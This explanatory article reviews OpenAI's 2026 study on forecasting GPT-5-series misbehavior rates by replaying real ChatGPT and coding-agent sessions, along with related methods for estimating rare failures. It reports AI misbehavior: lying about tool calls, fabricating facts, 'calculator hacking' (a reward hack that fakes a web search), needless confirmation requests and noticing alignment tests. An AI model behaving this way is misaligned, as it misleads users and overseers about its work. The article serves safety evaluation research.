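Instead of building synthetic conversations, a developer can replay real ones to forecast how a model will behave, then check the forecast after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for successive versions of GPT-5. They measured how often a model misbehaved in replayed and in real conversations. Comparing those rates shows how useful a close match is more directly than asking a judge whether the conversations look alike.

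### How OpenAI made and checked its forecasts

In this method, called deployment simulation, the unreleased model writes new replies to a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. A language model then grades every reply for a fixed list of known kinds, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

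The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of real use.

Of the 20 categories of misbehavior tracked for GPT-5.4, eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or content that encourages emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

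Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Their forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

### What the forecasts got right

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

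The high correlation between forecast and actual rates is only limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which covers only harmful content. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

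The difficult prompts are also real, but they are not a representative mix, because OpenAI chose them for having made earlier models misbehave. Three of their six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not detect a change. The simulation got all three right, but its extremism forecasts of 1 or 2 per 100,000 represent only a few replies in a sample of 200,000, so it may have been right partly by luck.

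In 6 of 9 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the size of the rates more accurately than an estimate based on the difficult prompts. The advantage was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

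| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). An earlier version of the analysis favored the simulation, though not significantly, but it contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was.

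The average depends heavily on a few common categories. It would have favored the simulation if the fabricated facts category had been left out. Leaving out lying about tools, where the simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise, would have made the simulation look much worse.

The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favors the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there. A developer also can't know before release which group a category will fall into. Still, someone who had assumed no change would have had no warning about the lies about tools, and providing such warnings is a large part of the purpose of testing before release.

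### Calculator hacking and the sampling environment

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a simulation of that model's deployment and found the behavior, so the audit would have revealed the problem before release.

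For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on this prediction would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's, but it more than tripled.

Such an error has two possible sources. The conversations may differ because people bring different requests to a new model, or the environment may differ, meaning the software and tools the model uses to produce its reply. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after the release. Apart from chance, any gap between the misbehavior rate in this replay and the real rate comes from the environment, since the conversations come from the same deployment. The gap between GPT-5.4's rates when replayed on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's comes from the conversations.

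The total error is the product of the two factors, which can partly cancel each other. The conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was sampling the replies through different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since addressed.

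Checking conversation features would not have revealed this error. When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, they are real use up to the last user message, so their lengths, topics and tone match real use in every combination. The total variation bound still holds, but only if a "situation" includes the software and tools around the model as well as the text.

Checking behavior works better than matching summary statistics. Before releasing a new model, a developer can replay the current model on its own past conversations and compare the resulting misbehavior rates with its known ones. A large gap would reveal a fault in the replay environment, but the check would miss a fault that affected only the new model.

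The conversations also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI adjusted its system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated its misbehavior rates by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, and it warns in the system card that such estimates reflect a particular point in time.

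### A close match can be too coarse to reveal the error

The replayed conversations did well on a realism check. Separate copies of GPT-5.2, acting as detectors, classified 5.38% of real conversations with GPT-5.2 and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, including coding benchmarks and tests for scheming, the rate was between 98.9% and 100%. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in its reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

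The first two rates look close, but the 0.26 percentage points between them is larger than each of the 20 forecast errors for GPT-5.4. The error for calculator hacking was 33.5 cases per 100,000, or 0.0335 points, about an eighth of that difference. The error for fabricated facts was 0.195 points. The detection rates concern GPT-5.2 and the forecast errors concern GPT-5.4, so this compares only their sizes, not their causes.

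Even if calculator hacking changed the detector's verdict every time it occurred, a realism check would need roughly seven million conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.0335 percentage points in a rate of about 5%. Counting cases of calculator hacking directly would take about 26,000 of each, because other conversations add almost no noise to the count.

The same problem affects any overall measure of resemblance. If a flaw appears in one conversation in 1,000, and a judge always spots it but guesses on the rest, the realism win rate falls only from 50% to 49.95%. But if the model misbehaved in every conversation with the flaw, those conversations would account for 100 cases of misbehavior per 100,000, more than the real rate of most categories in the study.

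### Older public conversations still gave useful forecasts

Replay can also work when the conversations plainly don't match current use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and that 3% contain only a greeting.

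The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, though the behavior did not exist when people wrote those messages.

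WildChat's average error was much smaller than the error for calculator hacking in a replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations, even though a comparison of lengths and dates would have ranked WildChat far below those conversations. Many common failures apparently depend more on the model than on the details of the conversation.

WildChat was much less useful for predicting failures related to long tasks and tools. In six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the rest. Most of the misalignment categories are in this group, yet the mean error across all the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6, so a few extreme cases probably account for the larger figure.

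They also asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether 15 models from four companies wrote anything misaligned in reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97), although Petri's conversations are synthetic and designed to elicit severe misbehavior.

This agreement is good evidence that an unrealistic test can rank models correctly. It is weaker evidence that either method measures severe misbehavior, because common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may dominate Petri's overall score, as Sheahan and Carroll point out. Newer models also tend to do better on both methods, which alone would produce much of the agreement.

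### Simulated tools in OpenAI's internal coding work

In an experiment separate from the ChatGPT forecasts, the researchers tried to fix the environment for agents. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each session, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tool results.

The tool simulator could consult the original session, so a command that also appeared there could return the same result. It also had a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to online services. A discriminator compared each simulated turn with the real one. The simulated turns had a win rate of 11.6% without these resources and 49.5% with all of them, just short of the 50% that would mean parity.

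The researchers had tuned the instructions for the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, alternating between the two. Improving the discriminator too reduces the Goodhart's law risk that the simulator gets better at passing the discriminator without becoming more realistic, but parity with a discriminator that wasn't used in the tuning would be stronger evidence.

Comparing behavior gives more reason for confidence. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones, "just about" within the margins of error according to OpenAI. The ChatGPT simulation had failed this test for calculator hacking. But the original session is less useful to the simulator when a new model takes a different path, so the match may be worse for the models that a developer most needs to test.

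### How many conversations a rare failure needs

Even a perfect replay can miss a rare enough failure. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind with at least ten examples in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, with at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each.

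With 700,000 conversations, the threshold is about 2.9 cases per 100,000. At that rate, the sample contains 20 examples on average and has fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations. It is optimistic to assume that the audit detects every behavior with at least ten examples, since calculator hacking is the only new behavior it has been shown to find.

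When a known behavior has its own grader, one case is enough to detect it, and OpenAI puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations is far rarer than that. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing even one example, while a product with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 a day.

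| Goal for a one-in-ten-million failure | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of at least one example | 30 million |
| At least ten examples, 99.5% of the time | 200 million |
| An estimate within about 20% of the true rate | 1 billion |

Larger samples don't help if the grader makes too many mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when content is rare, the relative error in its estimated rate depends mainly on the grader's false positives rather than the cases it misses. If a grader wrongly flags one reply in 100,000, a failure with a true rate of one in ten million will look about 100 times as common as it is. A tester can subtract the false positives, but only after measuring their rate very precisely.

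False positives can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose the true rates are 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 per 100,000 in real use, and the grader adds 30 false positives per 100,000 to both. The measured rates would be 35 and 50, so a fourfold error would look like an error of about 1.4 times.

### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, in which testers would take extra conversations from a risky group and give each one less weight, as with the missing Korean conscripts. Suppose that all of a model's one-in-ten-million failures occur in a risky group that makes up one conversation in 1,000. The group's failure rate is then one in 10,000. Replaying 300,000 conversations from it would produce about 30 failures, as many as replaying 300 million random ones.

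The saving depends on knowing which conversations are risky. If half of the failures occurred in other conversations and the tester replayed only the ones thought to be risky, the estimate would be half the true rate. Replaying another 10,000 conversations from the rest of the traffic would probably turn up no failures, but a single failure would raise the estimate to about one in 10,000. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that estimates can become unstable in this way when the scores used to find risky cases are poor and a few cases receive extreme weights.

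Testers can also learn more from conversations in which nothing went wrong. A model's replies to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing the behavior, even if the first reply is harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates these probabilities and extrapolates from the highest ones.

For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Jones and colleagues assume that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. In practice, they transform the ten highest values so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit a line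 to them.

One test of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts made from 900 queries predicted the highest probability among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. The forecasts can cover up to a thousand times as many queries as the test set, but the experiments could not check anything close to a billion real conversations.

The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it corrects for a test that is too small but not for one that is unrepresentative. Replayed conversations would fit this assumption much better than the queries in the experiments, which a language model wrote.

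Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use fewer samples to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each query. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample its replies, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

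Their results also show that sampling a single reply can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful first answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. The two versions would probably match in a check of length, topic and tone.

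Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on small models with single questions. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's replies. Eshra and colleagues keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, search for similar prompts that produce worse ones, and repeat. If each of four stages keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent one in 10,000 of the original distribution. But that distribution consists of artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues state that the probabilities they calculate are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

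None of these methods can find failures that occur only in situations missing from the chosen distribution, such as requests people won't make until a new model has a new tool.

### What replaying a single turn leaves open

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. The sample includes late turns of long conversations, but the new model did not write the earlier replies, just as in Anthropic's continuation tests.

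Suppose a model misbehaves late in a conversation 20% of the time if it made a certain mistake early on, and never otherwise. If the old model makes that mistake in 1% of conversations and the new one in 10%, replaying the old model's conversations would predict misbehavior in 0.2% of the new model's late replies, but the real rate would be 2%.

The error decomposition gives some evidence that this effect was small in ChatGPT. When GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, both the users' messages and the model that wrote the earlier replies changed, yet no category's rate changed by a factor of more than about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a model that behaved very differently in early turns might show a larger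 effect.

The graders also labeled only the last reply, so they could miss harm that builds up over weeks through replies that each look acceptable, such as a user's growing dependence on the model. The simulation underestimated emotional reliance by a factor of three, though that alone doesn't show that replaying one turn was the cause.

For coding agents, one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so a replay can cover a long stretch of the model's own work, but it still stops when the user would next respond. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their estimates to several turns by having a user simulator write the messages in between. The forecast's accuracy would then depend on whether the simulated user reacts to the new model as real people would.
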